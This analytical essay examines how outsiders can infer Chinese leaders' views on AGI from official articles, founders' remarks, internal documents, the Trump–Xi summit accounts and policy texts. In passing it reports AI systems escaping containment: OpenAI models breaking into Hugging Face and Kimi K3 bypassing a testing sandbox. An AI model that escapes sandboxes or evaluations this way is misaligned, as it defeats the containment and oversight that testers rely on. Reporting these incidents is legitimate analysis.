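Both men wrote about a real accident, and both drew a convenient lesson from it. An author can believe a warning and also make use of it, so a warning's usefulness to Beijing doesn't show that it is insincere.

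Diplomacy explains much of the *Qiushi* article. Qing Yuan argues that AI risks ignore borders, that no country can manage them alone, and that the world therefore needs a fairer system of governance, with China in a leading role. Greater risks make this argument stronger. The article also came out three days before Xi met Trump. But it is in Chinese, in a journal for Party officials, which is an indirect way to address Americans, although the editors surely know that foreign analysts read it.

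A wish to justify control at home explains the extinction warning less well. The argument for control appears more clearly in the *Beijing Youth Daily* commentary, Yu Yongjie's *最该被恐惧的，是手握"致命武器"的人* (2026), which plays down the danger from machines. Yu writes that no technology has yet brought doomsday and that people cause their own disasters. He argues that Westerners fear AI because capital controls their governments, whereas a strong state that truly represents the people can make technology beneficial. A government that wanted to reassure its citizens in this way would have little reason to tell them that AI might escape everyone's control. Warnings about deepfakes and fraud would serve it better, because these threaten order without making the state look helpless. Chen's essay fits this pattern much more closely than Qing Yuan's.

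Warnings about Chinese models would help to distinguish real concern from diplomatic messaging. Zhong and Meng wrote about an American accident, and Qing Yuan referred to "frontier models" without saying which country's. In August 2026, according to *The Straits Times*, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. A *People's Daily* commentary treating this as a sign of lost control would embarrass a Chinese company and weaken the complaint about American recklessness, so real worry would be the most likely reason for publishing it.

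Xi's warning about loss of control came up in a closed meeting as well as in public, which makes it harder to explain as diplomacy. Newspaper articles are public, so they can't provide that kind of evidence. A call for Chinese companies in particular to slow down would also be hard to explain as diplomacy. Zeng comes closest to making one, but in Chinese even he directs his request mainly at others.

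By contrast, a refusal to slow AI development is weak evidence that China's leaders do not fear it. In September 2026 *Global Times* reported that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in David Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, 2026). The same newspaper attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. A Chinese leader could share the researchers' fear and still reject a pause that would keep American companies ahead.

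Timing also helps in interpreting these texts. Zhong and Meng were reacting to the July accident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Qing Yuan wrote after it and just before a summit. The regulator's loss-of-control scenario dates from September 2024, almost two years before the accident, so neither the accident nor the summit can explain it.

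## Quotations from company founders and researchers

Chinese company founders talk about AGI much more freely than officials do, and they often use the English letters, so analysts don't have to translate the term. Analysts therefore tend to treat founders' remarks as a substitute for a statement of belief in AGI that the leadership has never made. They usually infer that the Party believes in AGI because a founder says AGI is his company's goal and the Party guides Chinese companies.

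An inference from a founder's statements about AGI to the beliefs of China's leaders can fail at every step. The founder may be exaggerating, or may mean something fairly modest by AGI. Even a sincere founder speaks for only one company. The step from the company to the government is the weakest, because a government can license, fund and praise a company without sharing its founder's expectations. Officials have many ordinary reasons to want a successful AI company, such as exports and prestige.

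A single quotation can support opposite conclusions about the state. The Jamestown Foundation article treated a remark by Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, as a sign of what the Party-state thinks. Chan quotes the same speech to show how differently companies and officials talk about AGI. Chan also points out that if Beijing wanted to hide an interest in AGI, it would probably stop founders from using the term so often. If that is right, a sudden silence among founders would be better evidence of Beijing's views than more interviews with them.

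### What the usual excerpts leave out

Most of the well-known lines come from three men.

| Speaker | Line, as people usually quote it | Date and occasion | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Our destination is AGI | July 2024, interview with the business outlet Waves | Chinese technology and business readers |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | The problem is chip bans, never money | The same interview | The same |
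| Wu Yongming, Alibaba | AGI is a certainty, and superintelligence comes next | September 2025, Alibaba's annual cloud-computing conference | Customers, developers and investors |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | The company exists to explore AGI | A podcast, shortly before February 2026 | Podcast listeners |

Liang's first line is only part of his answer. In ChinaTalk's translation, *Deepseek*, Waves asks why DeepSeek designed its own model architecture when most Chinese companies copied Llama, Meta's open model. Liang replies that copying is reasonable for a company that wants to make applications, then says that DeepSeek's destination is AGI. He adds that Chinese companies had long been used to letting others innovate while they made money from applications. Waves describes DeepSeek as the only one of China's seven leading large-model start-ups that concentrates on research and does not pursue consumer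 products.

Liang's full answer, including the omitted first half, shows how unusual he thought he was. Quoting it as typical of China in 2024 nearly reverses its meaning.

Liang was probably not echoing an official phrase either, because High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, announced its large model on 11 April 2023, seventeen days before the Politburo's clause on general AI. In 暗涌Waves' interview *The Madness of High-Flyer* (May 2023), he said AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could do next.

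People often cite Liang's line about chips as proof that American export controls work. Waves had asked whether DeepSeek planned to raise money, and Liang answered that it had no such plans in the short term, since money had never been the problem and bans on advanced chips were. He was explaining why he didn't need investors. Elsewhere in the interview he gave other reasons for China's lag, saying that Chinese innovation lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. He did take the shortage of computing power seriously. He estimated that China's best models needed about four times as much of it as the world's best, twice as much because of their structure and training, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. An analyst could fairly use this as evidence about one laboratory's constraints in mid-2024, but it has no bearing on what the government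 expected from AI.

Wu's original remark is slightly more guarded than the usual paraphrase. In Chan's translation, he calls AGI "something that the industry now regards as a matter of certainty". In the next sentence he switches to "we believe" and calls AGI a new starting point, and he then predicts a superintelligence that improves itself. He plainly agrees with the industry, so the difference is small, but a paraphrase that leaves out the industry is easier to misread as the Chinese state's view. He gives no date for AGI in the passage.

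Wu had earlier described AGI in commercial terms. In early 2025, as Alibaba committed more than 380 billion yuan to cloud and AI hardware over three years, he called AGI the company's "ultimate goal". ChinaTalk quotes him as saying that AGI would be able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities and that, because wages make up half of the world's GDP, it would create the world's largest industry. He was estimating the size of a market in which Alibaba was investing heavily. By the autumn, the company's ultimate goal had become superintelligence.

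Zhang, Zhipu's chief executive, told the podcast that his company wasn't founded *simply* (单纯) to make money and that its original aim was to explore what AGI ultimately is. People read more into this than he said. "Simply" allows that making money was also a goal, and wanting to find out what AGI is doesn't commit him to believing that it is close, or even possible.

None of the four quotations includes a timeline for AGI. Chan notes that Chinese technology leaders don't give the very short timelines that some American ones do. A rare exception is a senior DeepSeek researcher who warned in 2025 that AI could take over human work in 10 to 20 years. So even as evidence about founders, the quotations mostly show that they think AGI is feasible, with little indication of how soon they expect it.

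### Quoting the pessimists

Analysts who doubt that China is seriously pursuing AGI also quote company researchers. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, spoke pessimistically at a Tsinghua University summit about how much more computing power American laboratories had. But a researcher who complains that he can't spare enough chips for research presumably thinks the research is worth doing. Lin's complaint was about who is ahead, and he could make it while being convinced that AGI is coming.

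Both sides of the debate quote Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu. The Believer in ChinaTalk's staged debate quotes him on planning for AGI with an "aim to lead the world". *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), a study by Hannas, Chang and colleagues at CSET, includes him among the sceptics. It quotes him as saying that scaling up models "still has a long way to go" but doesn't guarantee general AI, and that human-level AI would need to be embodied in the world. Tang can consistently want to build AGI and doubt that larger language models alone will get there, but an analyst who uses only one of these quotations will give a misleading picture of his views.

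The date of a quotation also matters, because some people change their minds. The investor Zhu Xiaohu called believers in AGI "delusional" in early 2024. A year later he said that DeepSeek was "almost" making him believe in it. An article about Chinese investors could quote either statement alone and miss the change.

### Recursive self-improvement

In 2026 Chinese researchers began to talk publicly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. This might seem closer to the leadership's beliefs than general talk of AGI. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) explains the strategic logic of the idea, which is that the first company or country to achieve it would gain an unassailable lead.

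Tang made the most concrete claim. According to 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026), he posted it on 17 September on X, an American platform that people in mainland China can't normally open. He reported that within two weeks the company's GLM-5.3-Flash model had helped to triple the throughput of the system that runs it, on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) explains that an AI agent given only the information that throughput has fallen by 20% can't identify which part of the system is at fault, and that a full test takes hours. Tang's team therefore gave the agent quick checks on small pieces of the system that showed whether a calculation was right, where the time was going, and which option was faster under which conditions. The agent used these checks to trace one delay to a lock in the code that stopped two processes from overlapping. Fixing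 it cut the overhead of moving certain data from over 30% to under 1%.

This is impressive engineering, and it is a loop in the sense that the model improved a system it runs on. But the change made the model faster at serving users, not smarter. Tang wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement and that only the smallest loop existed. People still set the goals and reviewed every high-risk change. The 凤凰网 headline mentioned the loop but left out "still far from", so anyone who reads only the headline will think Zhipu claimed much more than it did.

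Li (2026) writes in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that by November Tang was describing recursive self-improvement as a critical route to AGI that would also create new risks for human oversight. That summer, Liang had told investors that DeepSeek's next model should first of all be useful to DeepSeek, because it could then help build the version after it, and that this was the fastest route to AGI (The Low Down, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*).

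At the Tsinghua summit, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, expressed confidence that Chinese teams can quickly copy a proven path. That view is in tension with the strategic argument for self-improvement, but he wasn't talking about recursive self-improvement in particular, and a fast enough self-improvement loop might make copying hopeless.

Researchers have also written about the idea at length. In September 2026 thirty-five Chinese authors, some of them from ByteDance, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a paper called "The Last AI Built by Humans". The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises its five levels:

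1. AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
2. AI finds its own weak spots and decides how to fix them.
3. AI decides what the model should learn next.
4. AI decides how the model adapts after release.
5. AI redesigns the process of improvement itself.

The thirty-five authors sorted 491 existing papers onto this ladder. About 370 belonged to the two lowest levels and about 29, or 6%, to the top one. These figures count papers by subject, so they don't mean that 6% of systems can already redesign their own improvement. Whether gains can be sustained from one generation of models to the next remains an open problem. Even at level 5, the authors allow people to set the objectives and veto a release.

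An analyst could easily quote the paper's alarming title beside the names of the institutions. The two English accounts frame the paper differently. The Rundown AI reports that it presents self-improvement as a milestone, whereas American laboratories treat it as a risk. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* introduces the paper as a way to reduce the rising cost of developing AI. The Rundown AI sensibly adds that the paper reflects its authors' outlook, and that the Chinese government's tolerance for the risk remains unclear.

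Officials certainly heard the argument in one case. Chow reports that Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, spoke to a room full of policymakers and investors at the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum in March 2026. She predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year and said that a practical path to it had begun to appear. Her speech doesn't show whether the policymakers there believed her or whether any of them had much influence.

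### Why founders talk about AGI

The most obvious motive for Tang's post is raising money. A week earlier, Zhipu had raised 33.5 billion yuan and assigned 60% of it, about 20 billion, to recursive self-improvement. The post gave investors in the Hong Kong-listed company an early sign of progress. Tang could still be sincere. Zhipu made a commitment when it told shareholders how it would spend their money, so its spending announcement is better evidence of its beliefs than anything its founders say in interviews. But the commitment is fairly loose. The announcement divides the aim into models that generate their own training data, agents that build their own training environments, and software that tunes its own infrastructure, and a company could justify quite a lot of ordinary work under those headings.

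Liang said that AGI was the goal in 2024, when he had no plans to raise money, and again in the summer of 2026, when he was trying to raise a lot. Fundraising therefore can't be his main reason for saying it. Recruitment might be, since in the 2024 interview he explains that he hires mostly new graduates and that publishing work openly gives talented people a sense of accomplishment. The prospect of solving the hardest problem in the field would attract such people, whether or not he also believes in it. Tang has also addressed his own staff. According to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026), he announced a new research plan in a letter to employees in July, though the letter reached the press and so was hardly private.

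The investor meeting is the nearest thing to private speech by a Chinese founder on this subject. Minutes of the four-hour conversation leaked in late July 2026. A Chinese copy posted by Gelonghui carries a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. But ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* relays a report that Liang was so furious about the leak that he paused a funding round and delayed plans to list the company, which suggests the minutes are genuine.

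Parts of the minutes are convincing because they could harm Liang. He reportedly told investors that his competitors needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, since DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support a domestic supply of hardware. A founder tailoring his remarks to either Washington or Beijing would have left that out. He was as committed to AGI as he is in public, and he admitted that his team didn't yet know how to achieve it. According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting, which suggests that neither he nor the investors thought of them as a business risk.

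Founders also borrow the state's language. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's retreat in the 1930s, which the Party celebrates as a story of endurance. Liang used the phrase "historic mission" at the investor meeting when talking about breaking America's hold on hardware. Tang emphasized the Chinese-made chips in his post. If founders adjust their speech to please officials, their remarks show what they think officials want to hear, which in two of these three cases was self-reliance in chips. Three remarks are too few to prove anything, but the emphasis on self-reliance fits with what officials have been saying for years.

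### Sampling instead of picking

Researchers can avoid selective quotation by choosing speakers according to a rule and then reporting whatever they said. The CSET study partly does this. Hannas and colleagues wanted to know what Chinese scientists thought was wrong with large language models as a route to general AI (roughly what others call AGI). They began with public statements by ten senior scientists at leading institutes. They then searched CSET's database for papers from 2021 onwards that had mainly Chinese authors and mentioned both general AI and language models. They found 35 papers this way and another 43 through web searches. The lead analyst rejected 15 as off topic. A subject expert read the remaining 63 and picked out 24 as examples of research on problems that keep language models from becoming general.

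Hannas and colleagues found a "high degree of skepticism" that language models would lead to general AI by themselves. The scientists criticized the models' weak reasoning, heavy use of data and computing power, and lack of contact with the physical world. Many preferred approaches based on the brain or on robots. Several of those who expressed these views in public had also written some of the 24 papers, so their statements weren't only meant for the press. Hannas and colleagues concluded that major elements of China's AI community were pursuing other paths to general AI with state backing, and that this might give China an advantage.

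The study is good evidence that doubts about language models were common and respectable among senior Chinese scientists before 2025, but it doesn't measure how common they were. Hannas and colleagues were looking for criticism and listed the best examples they found, so 24 out of 63 is not the share of sceptics. A scientist who writes about a model's hallucinations may only want to fix them, and the 24 papers include a survey of hallucination and a paper on more efficient fine-tuning. A quarter of the list also reflects the views of one scientist, Zhu Songchun, who is an author of six of the papers and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence on the premise that language models are a dead end.

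Zhu also has an institute to fund. Hannas and colleagues warn that in the West, companies with a financial interest in language models drown out other views. This is fair, but they don't apply the same suspicion to Chinese directors whose budgets depend on the alternatives. (Everyone in this debate is selling something, including the professors.)

The weakest part of the study for our purposes is a passage about the leadership near the end. Hannas and colleagues suggest that Beijing probably supports other kinds of general AI partly because large statistical models are hard to control and censor. They rely heavily on Zhu, who argues that an AI with built-in values would be safer and more trustworthy, and they say his approach addresses the ruling elite's fear that large models will subvert its rule. It may well appeal to officials for that reason. But Zhu's argument is only evidence of what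 a scientist offers the state. We would need evidence from the state itself to know whether officials were persuaded.

A better sample would fix the speakers in advance, for instance the heads of the ten Chinese laboratories with the strongest models. It would include all their public remarks over a set period, and record separately whether each one bears on feasibility, nearness, decisive advantage or loss of control, along with the occasion and the audience. Repeating it every year would show whether talk of self-improvement really rose in 2026 or whether foreign journalists had started to look for it. The sample would still cover only laboratory heads. Asking a thousand scientists instead of ten would give a more precise estimate of scientists' opinions, but it would not show how far the Politburo shares them.

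### When founders are informative

Founders are more useful as evidence of leaders' views when officials invite them to meetings, because the invitation is an official decision, unlike a founder's remarks on a podcast. On 20 January 2025 Premier Li Qiang held a symposium on the draft of his annual work report, and Liang was among the guests asked for their opinions. According to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, he looked conspicuously young among the academics, officials and heads of state-owned companies. The symposium took place a week before DeepSeek's success sent technology shares tumbling around the world, so somebody in the government had picked him out before he was famous abroad.

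It is harder to say what officials wanted from Liang. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate notes that the work report that followed included the AI Plus initiative, which was already in the previous year's report, along with wide application of large models and AI-equipped phones and computers. If Liang argued for AGI, the premier's drafters didn't take it up. When Xi met business leaders a few weeks after Liang's meeting with the premier, hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats. The Skeptic adds that Li Keqiang, an earlier premier, courted Alibaba's founder Jack Ma in 2013, years before regulators turned on the company.

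Other invitations are similarly ambiguous. Li Qiang invited Yan Junjie to a meeting in early 2026, a few weeks after MiniMax listed in Hong Kong, so officials may have been interested in the listing. Zhang Peng helped chair the launch of a trillion-yuan AI support programme from the state-owned Bank of China in January 2025. But the programme also covers robots, biomanufacturing and new materials, so his role shows only that the bank considered Zhipu important. An invitation to someone known only for believing that AGI is near would be better evidence of official interest in AGI.

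Researchers' vocabulary seems to reach official writers, sometimes fairly quickly. The Beijing city government's measures of May 2023 had four items on large models and a fifth on "exploring new paths" to general AI, meaning robots and brain-inspired systems. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a former vice minister of science, said that China should explore general AI by multiple paths. Two years later the five-year plan had a clause about exploring general AI's development path or paths. These precedents make it more plausible that the clause was partly a hedge against relying on language models, as Trivium China thought, although the wording could have come from many other places. Similarly, Qing Yuan used the idea of "self-evolution" in *Qiushi* eight months after Luo spoke to policymakers about it.

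Founders also know things about how the state treats them that no outsider does. At the leaked meeting, Liang said that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if DeepSeek fails. ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally, since he was probably assuring investors that he would be careful with their money. He was also talking about a rescue, so the remark doesn't show that DeepSeek gets no help while it succeeds. Still, the head of the Chinese company best known for pursuing AGI was telling people who were about to risk their own money that they shouldn't count on the state. That would have been a strange thing to say if the leadership had privately decided that AGI was near and that DeepSeek would build it.

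## Private deliberation: what outsiders can and cannot see

China's leaders do much of their arguing in documents that foreigners never read. Wang divides the Party's information into three systems, which differ in who may read a document and whether readers may disagree with it.

| System | Rough American equivalent | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Classified (three grades of secrecy) | Confidential, Secret and Top Secret | High |
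| Internal (内部, *neibu*) | Unclassified, for official use only | Low, because officials may still debate the matter |
| Open (公开, *gongkai*) | Official publications | High, and policed by propaganda organs |

An internal report (the middle row) is more secret than a *People's Daily* editorial but has less authority, because it may be one side of an argument that is still going on. So a more secret document isn't always closer to the truth, though many people assume it is. If somebody leaked an internal report predicting AGI by 2030, we would learn that one official or scholar thought so and felt free to tell superiors, but another internal report might disagree.

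Wang describes many separate internal channels, each limited to particular offices, so there is no single archive to leak. Classified papers would be better evidence of what the leaders have decided, but Wang leaves the classified system out of the study because the open literature contains so little about it.

### From draft to published text

Wu Guoguang, who once took part in this system, described how central Party documents come about in five stages, which Wang summarises:

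1. The leadership chooses a drafting team.
2. Political leaders tell the team what they want.
3. The team does its research and writes a draft.
4. Leaders and other interested bodies comment, and the team revises, often at length.
5. The responsible body, usually the Politburo, approves the text, and officials distribute it.

Disagreements surface in the fourth stage, which can be long. The report to a Party congress receives several thousand suggested revisions over about a year. According to Party media, the 2013 decision on economic reform took 200 days and went back to Xi repeatedly.

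In *Ghostwriters of Reform*, Zhao (2025) draws on nearly forty years in rural policy to describe how policy documents are drafted. As a junior official, Zhao proofread the 1983 document that abolished the people's communes. Zhao explains that a drafter has to know where the leaders disagree, because careful wording can sometimes accommodate both sides. Zhao's former chief, Du Runsheng, excelled at this and found acceptable language on household farming and hired labour when both were contentious. Zhao recommends reading those documents beside their successive drafts, but for AI policy, foreigners have only the final versions.

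A vague phrase in a Chinese plan may therefore be a compromise between people who disagreed. A believer in AGI and a sceptic could both approve the 2026 clause about exploring a path to "general AI". But drafters also write vaguely about things that nobody cares enough to argue over, and without the drafts we can't tell whether this clause was a compromise or simply didn't matter much to anyone.

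Zhao's experience also bears on the Politburo's study sessions. In 2006 Zhao was the main lecturer at one, and also drafted the speech that the general secretary gave after the lecture. The preparations went through several rounds of internal discussion. If officials still work this way, most of what Xi said after the AI lecture in April 2025 existed before the lecturer opened his mouth. The readout would then be a good guide to what the bureaucracy had agreed on and a poor guide to how Xi reacted to what he heard. (This is one drafter's experience under an earlier leader, so the practice may have changed.)

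### A dispute that became visible

Open sources sometimes reveal private disagreements. Wang's main example is Xi's long effort to raise national security to the same level as development.

Jiang Zemin, then general secretary, introduced the phrase that constrained Xi in 2002, and some version of it has appeared in every Party congress report since. Xi began to weaken it in three speeches in 2014 by trying several formulas for how development relates to security. One made development the foundation of security and security the precondition for development, another gave the two equal emphasis, and a third combined them in an integrated approach.

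Officials who dislike a leader's new phrase can quietly avoid repeating it or promote a rival phrase, though promoting a rival has been extremely rare since Jiang's time. Party media did not promote any of Xi's formulas widely, and the main collective documents of 2015 and 2016 kept the old ranking. Even Xi's report to the 2017 congress kept a version of Jiang's phrase.

In 2020 the pattern changed within months. A Central Committee meeting, the proposals for the next five-year plan and several Politburo meetings all adopted the phrase "an integrated approach to development and security". Xi lectured the Politburo on the approach that December, and the phrase began appearing hundreds of times in newspapers.

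Wang infers that other leaders had probably opposed Xi's change, that lower officials had quietly held back without a clear signal from above, and that the leadership had reached agreement by 2020. The agreement is close to certain, since the documents of that year endorse the formula and the earlier ones don't. The resistance is less certain, because Xi was offering several phrases at once and a cautious official might have waited to see which would last. Events may also have changed people's minds, since by late 2020 China had been through a trade war and most of a year of the pandemic.

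The newspaper count is weaker evidence of resistance than it looks. Wang searched for the final wording, 统筹发展和安全. The nearest formula from 2014, 统筹发展安全两件大事, omits 和 ("and"), so the search would have missed an official who loyally repeated it. The count had also risen from zero in 2016 to 47 in 2017, three years before it surged.

Resistance still best explains the collective documents, whose drafters restated the old ranking when they could easily have blurred it. But we don't know who resisted or what they said, and knowing about the dispute didn't make the next step easy to predict. Wang admits to misreading tifa too, and cites an October 2022 Bloomberg article about the possibility that Xi would drop "development first". A few days later, Xi's report to the Party congress kept the phrase, slightly revised.

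The changing use of "general AI" in official texts is not evidence of the same pattern in AI policy. The term appears in the Politburo's April 2023 readout, is missing from the April 2025 one, and returns in the 2026 plan. No leader had launched it as a slogan that officials were expected to repeat, so omitting it was not disobedience. The published texts might look the same whether the leaders argued fiercely about AGI during those three years or barely mentioned it.

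### Glimpses of private discussion on AI

The lecturers at the two Politburo study sessions on AI are the only outside experts we can name who certainly briefed the whole Politburo on it. Both have published views that touch on AGI. Zheng Nanning, who lectured in 2025, was the lead author of a 2017 paper on "hybrid-augmented intelligence". It argues that machines will never completely replace people, however intelligent they become, because human life is too uncertain and its problems too open-ended. It therefore proposes combining human judgement with machine intelligence. Gao Wen, who lectured in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the risks of strong AI. It lists opaque models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that people might be unable to control.

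If each man told the Politburo what he had published, its members heard in 2025 that people would stay indispensable. But Zheng's paper was eight years old by then and predated ChatGPT, and Gao's appeared three years after his lecture. Zhao's account also suggests that Politburo lectures are commissioned, and that other officials discuss and revise them, so the lecturer may not have been free to give his own opinions. The choice of Zheng is probably better evidence than his old paper, because it shows that the organisers were comfortable with an establishment scientist who had doubts about machines replacing people, though they may have picked him for his seniority.

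Advisers also write internal reports. Wang quotes He Yiting, then a vice president of the Central Party School, who called internal publication the most important way for the school's experts to advise decision-makers. The leadership also regularly asks the Chinese Academy of Sciences for research. Zeng Yi, who called in *People's Daily* for slowing down, works there, so it is quite possible that someone has sent the leaders a paper on superintelligence.

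Outsiders mostly learn about such papers from their authors. Chinese academics like to list the written comments that leaders have made on their reports, but a comment shows only that a leader saw the report, not that he agreed with it. Signed articles may offer a slightly better view. Wang suggests that an article by an influential individual represents one of probably several positions officials could be discussing internally. If so, the public disagreement between Zeng and Yang Jianlei, who thought panic about machines could lead to strategic misjudgement, may reflect a similar private one.

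An adviser's idea can reach China's leaders. By 2013 a textbook on Chinese military strategy had set the air force the goal of becoming a "world-class air force", and in 2016 Xi called on all the armed forces to become a "world-class military". Wang thinks the second phrase very likely came from the first. This makes it more plausible that Rong and Hu's essay on AGI and war could influence the high command, since they teach at the National Defense University, which advises it. However, Wang started with Xi's phrase and looked for its source. Nobody has counted the proposals that had no influence, and most presumably have none.

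Unofficial dialogues, often called "track two" talks, bring together scholars, scientists, retired officials and company staff from both countries. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had held confidential meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. In March 2024 prominent Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on a list of "red lines", including AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. The meetings show that well-connected Chinese scientists are at least willing to sign a statement about such dangers, and may take them seriously.

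Using these conversations as evidence about the leadership is much harder. The foreigners who attend meetings on AI safety want to hear that Beijing is worried, and the Chinese who attend know this. Similarly, investors want to hear that Beijing cares about applications, and will find someone who says so. Chinese participants may need permission to travel or have to report back afterwards, so they have reason to stay near the official line. Those who stray from it may be trying to impress their hosts. The organisers also depend on being invited back, and confidentiality rules keep anyone else from checking what people said.

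Remarks that disappoint the listener deserve more trust. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, people close to the regulators gave Alvin Wang Graylin the impression that in practice "safety" still meant controlling information. A visitor interested in loss of control would not have wanted to hear this, so they were probably not flattering him. This is still only Graylin's impression of what those people thought the regulators believed.

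Press reports that rely on unnamed officials have some of the same problems, and readers can't judge whether the source was present at the discussions described. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might reveal confidential information. Many people receive an instruction like this, so a journalist can check it with several of them. A leader's expectations about AGI are harder to check, because few people know them and those few have strong reasons to keep quiet. If the travel report is accurate, it is evidence that Beijing thinks AI is important, but not necessarily that it expects AGI, since a government might protect jet-engine designers in the same way.

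### Two accounts of one meeting

On 19 November 2026 Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and both sides described the meeting within about a day. Neither published a transcript.

According to jacquesthibs, Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific in a television interview that day, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Bessent described the agreement in two ways. One was that people should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and the other was that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first rule but not the second.

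In his only sentence on AI in the Chinese-language record, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI's safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The sentence comes at the end of his remarks, after drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud, and doesn't mention armed forces. The same record includes an explicit agreement between the two sides to draw up an action plan for the relationship. If the drafters thought the leaders had also agreed on military AI, they could have recorded it there.

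According to the Chinese record, Trump also proposed more cooperation in agricultural products, energy and "superintelligence" (超级智能). The official English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), omits this remark, possibly just because it is shorter. A search for "superintelligence" in the Chinese text would find the word attributed to Trump, whereas Xi uses "artificial intelligence".

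In September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House said that he and Trump had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. CNA reported that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected Trump's term and attached importance to it. Two months later, Xi was still using the old term. So at least once, "agreed" in an American account seems to have meant something closer to "did not object".

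The same may have happened in November. Bessent could have turned Xi's general sentence about human control into a military commitment, or Trump could have raised military use and taken a polite reply for assent. Bessent also had a reason to make the agreement sound firm, because he was presenting it as one of the trip's main achievements.

Xi may also have agreed, and his officials may have left the commitment out of their published account. Chinese officials treat published texts as instructions, so publishing the commitment would have amounted to ordering the armed forces to follow it. But when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the point in their summaries. That promise was narrower and probably constrained China little, whereas a rule about all military decisions could restrict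 weapons that it is developing. The most likely explanation seems to be that Xi assented loosely in conversation, and that the Americans counted this as an agreement but the Chinese did not. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Both accounts support the claim that Xi wants people to stay in control of AI, which he had already said publicly in July. Neither records how long the two men talked about AI, or whether anyone asked how soon machines might match people.

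### Policy and belief

Some analysts think this secrecy matters little, because the public texts are orders to provinces, banks and thousands of companies, which can't carry out a policy that Beijing hides from them. The Party also checks lower-level documents against the leadership's, so a deliberately misleading plan would first mislead the Party's own officials. If the leaders had decided to mobilise the whole country to build AGI, they would have to say so in their plans.

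The opposing view is that public texts leave out most of what an analyst wants to know. Officials kept Xi's blunter remarks of January 2026 out of the next day's readout, and the disagreement over development and security went on for years behind a public appearance of agreement. Military thinking is even harder to see, because soldiers' orders are not published and the research institutions that advise the high command write for readers with security clearance.

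How much a secret policy could differ from the public one depends largely on how many people have to carry it out. AI Plus needs hospitals, factories and city governments to implement it, so its public text can't be far from the real policy. A secret project at one laboratory could run on classified orders, so we could infer almost nothing from its absence from a five-year plan. Public texts are therefore better evidence against a hidden national mobilisation than against a hidden project or a military programme.

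This argument is about policy, and policy doesn't necessarily reveal what leaders believe. Leaders have to tell officials what to do, but they don't have to tell them what they expect to happen. Three Politburo members could support AI Plus for different reasons. One who expects AGI within five years could support it because it builds up the companies and computing power that AGI will need. One who thinks AGI is a fantasy could support it because factories need better software, and one who has never given AGI much thought could support it because Xi does. All three could approve the same text even though the leadership had no single belief about AGI.

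Zhao describes official writing as impersonal work in somebody else's name, for which the institution is responsible. That is a good reason not to treat a speech as a record of the speaker's private thoughts, though a general secretary has more power than anyone else to change the draft. Wang is more optimistic and thinks tifa give some insight into leaders' perceptions, because they show what the Party tells itself it is doing and why. This seems right for questions the Party has settled, such as whether AI is strategically important. The Party has announced no position on when AGI will arrive, although individual leaders presumably have their guesses.

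A belief held by China's leaders has to show up in public texts only when it changes what many officials must do. If the leaders became convinced that AI would take half of all office jobs within five years, the ministries responsible for schools, pensions and employment would need new orders, and some of those would be public. If they instead became convinced that AGI was five years away but thought the right preparation was more chips, more electricity and wider use of AI, they could keep publishing their current plans.

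## Spending, rules and institutions as a check on words

Analysts who distrust official wording look at budgets, research institutes and regulations. An official can praise general AI without spending anything, but money spent on one project isn't available for another. Leaders who thought AGI was a fantasy might allow a plan to mention it, but they would be unlikely to spend much on it.

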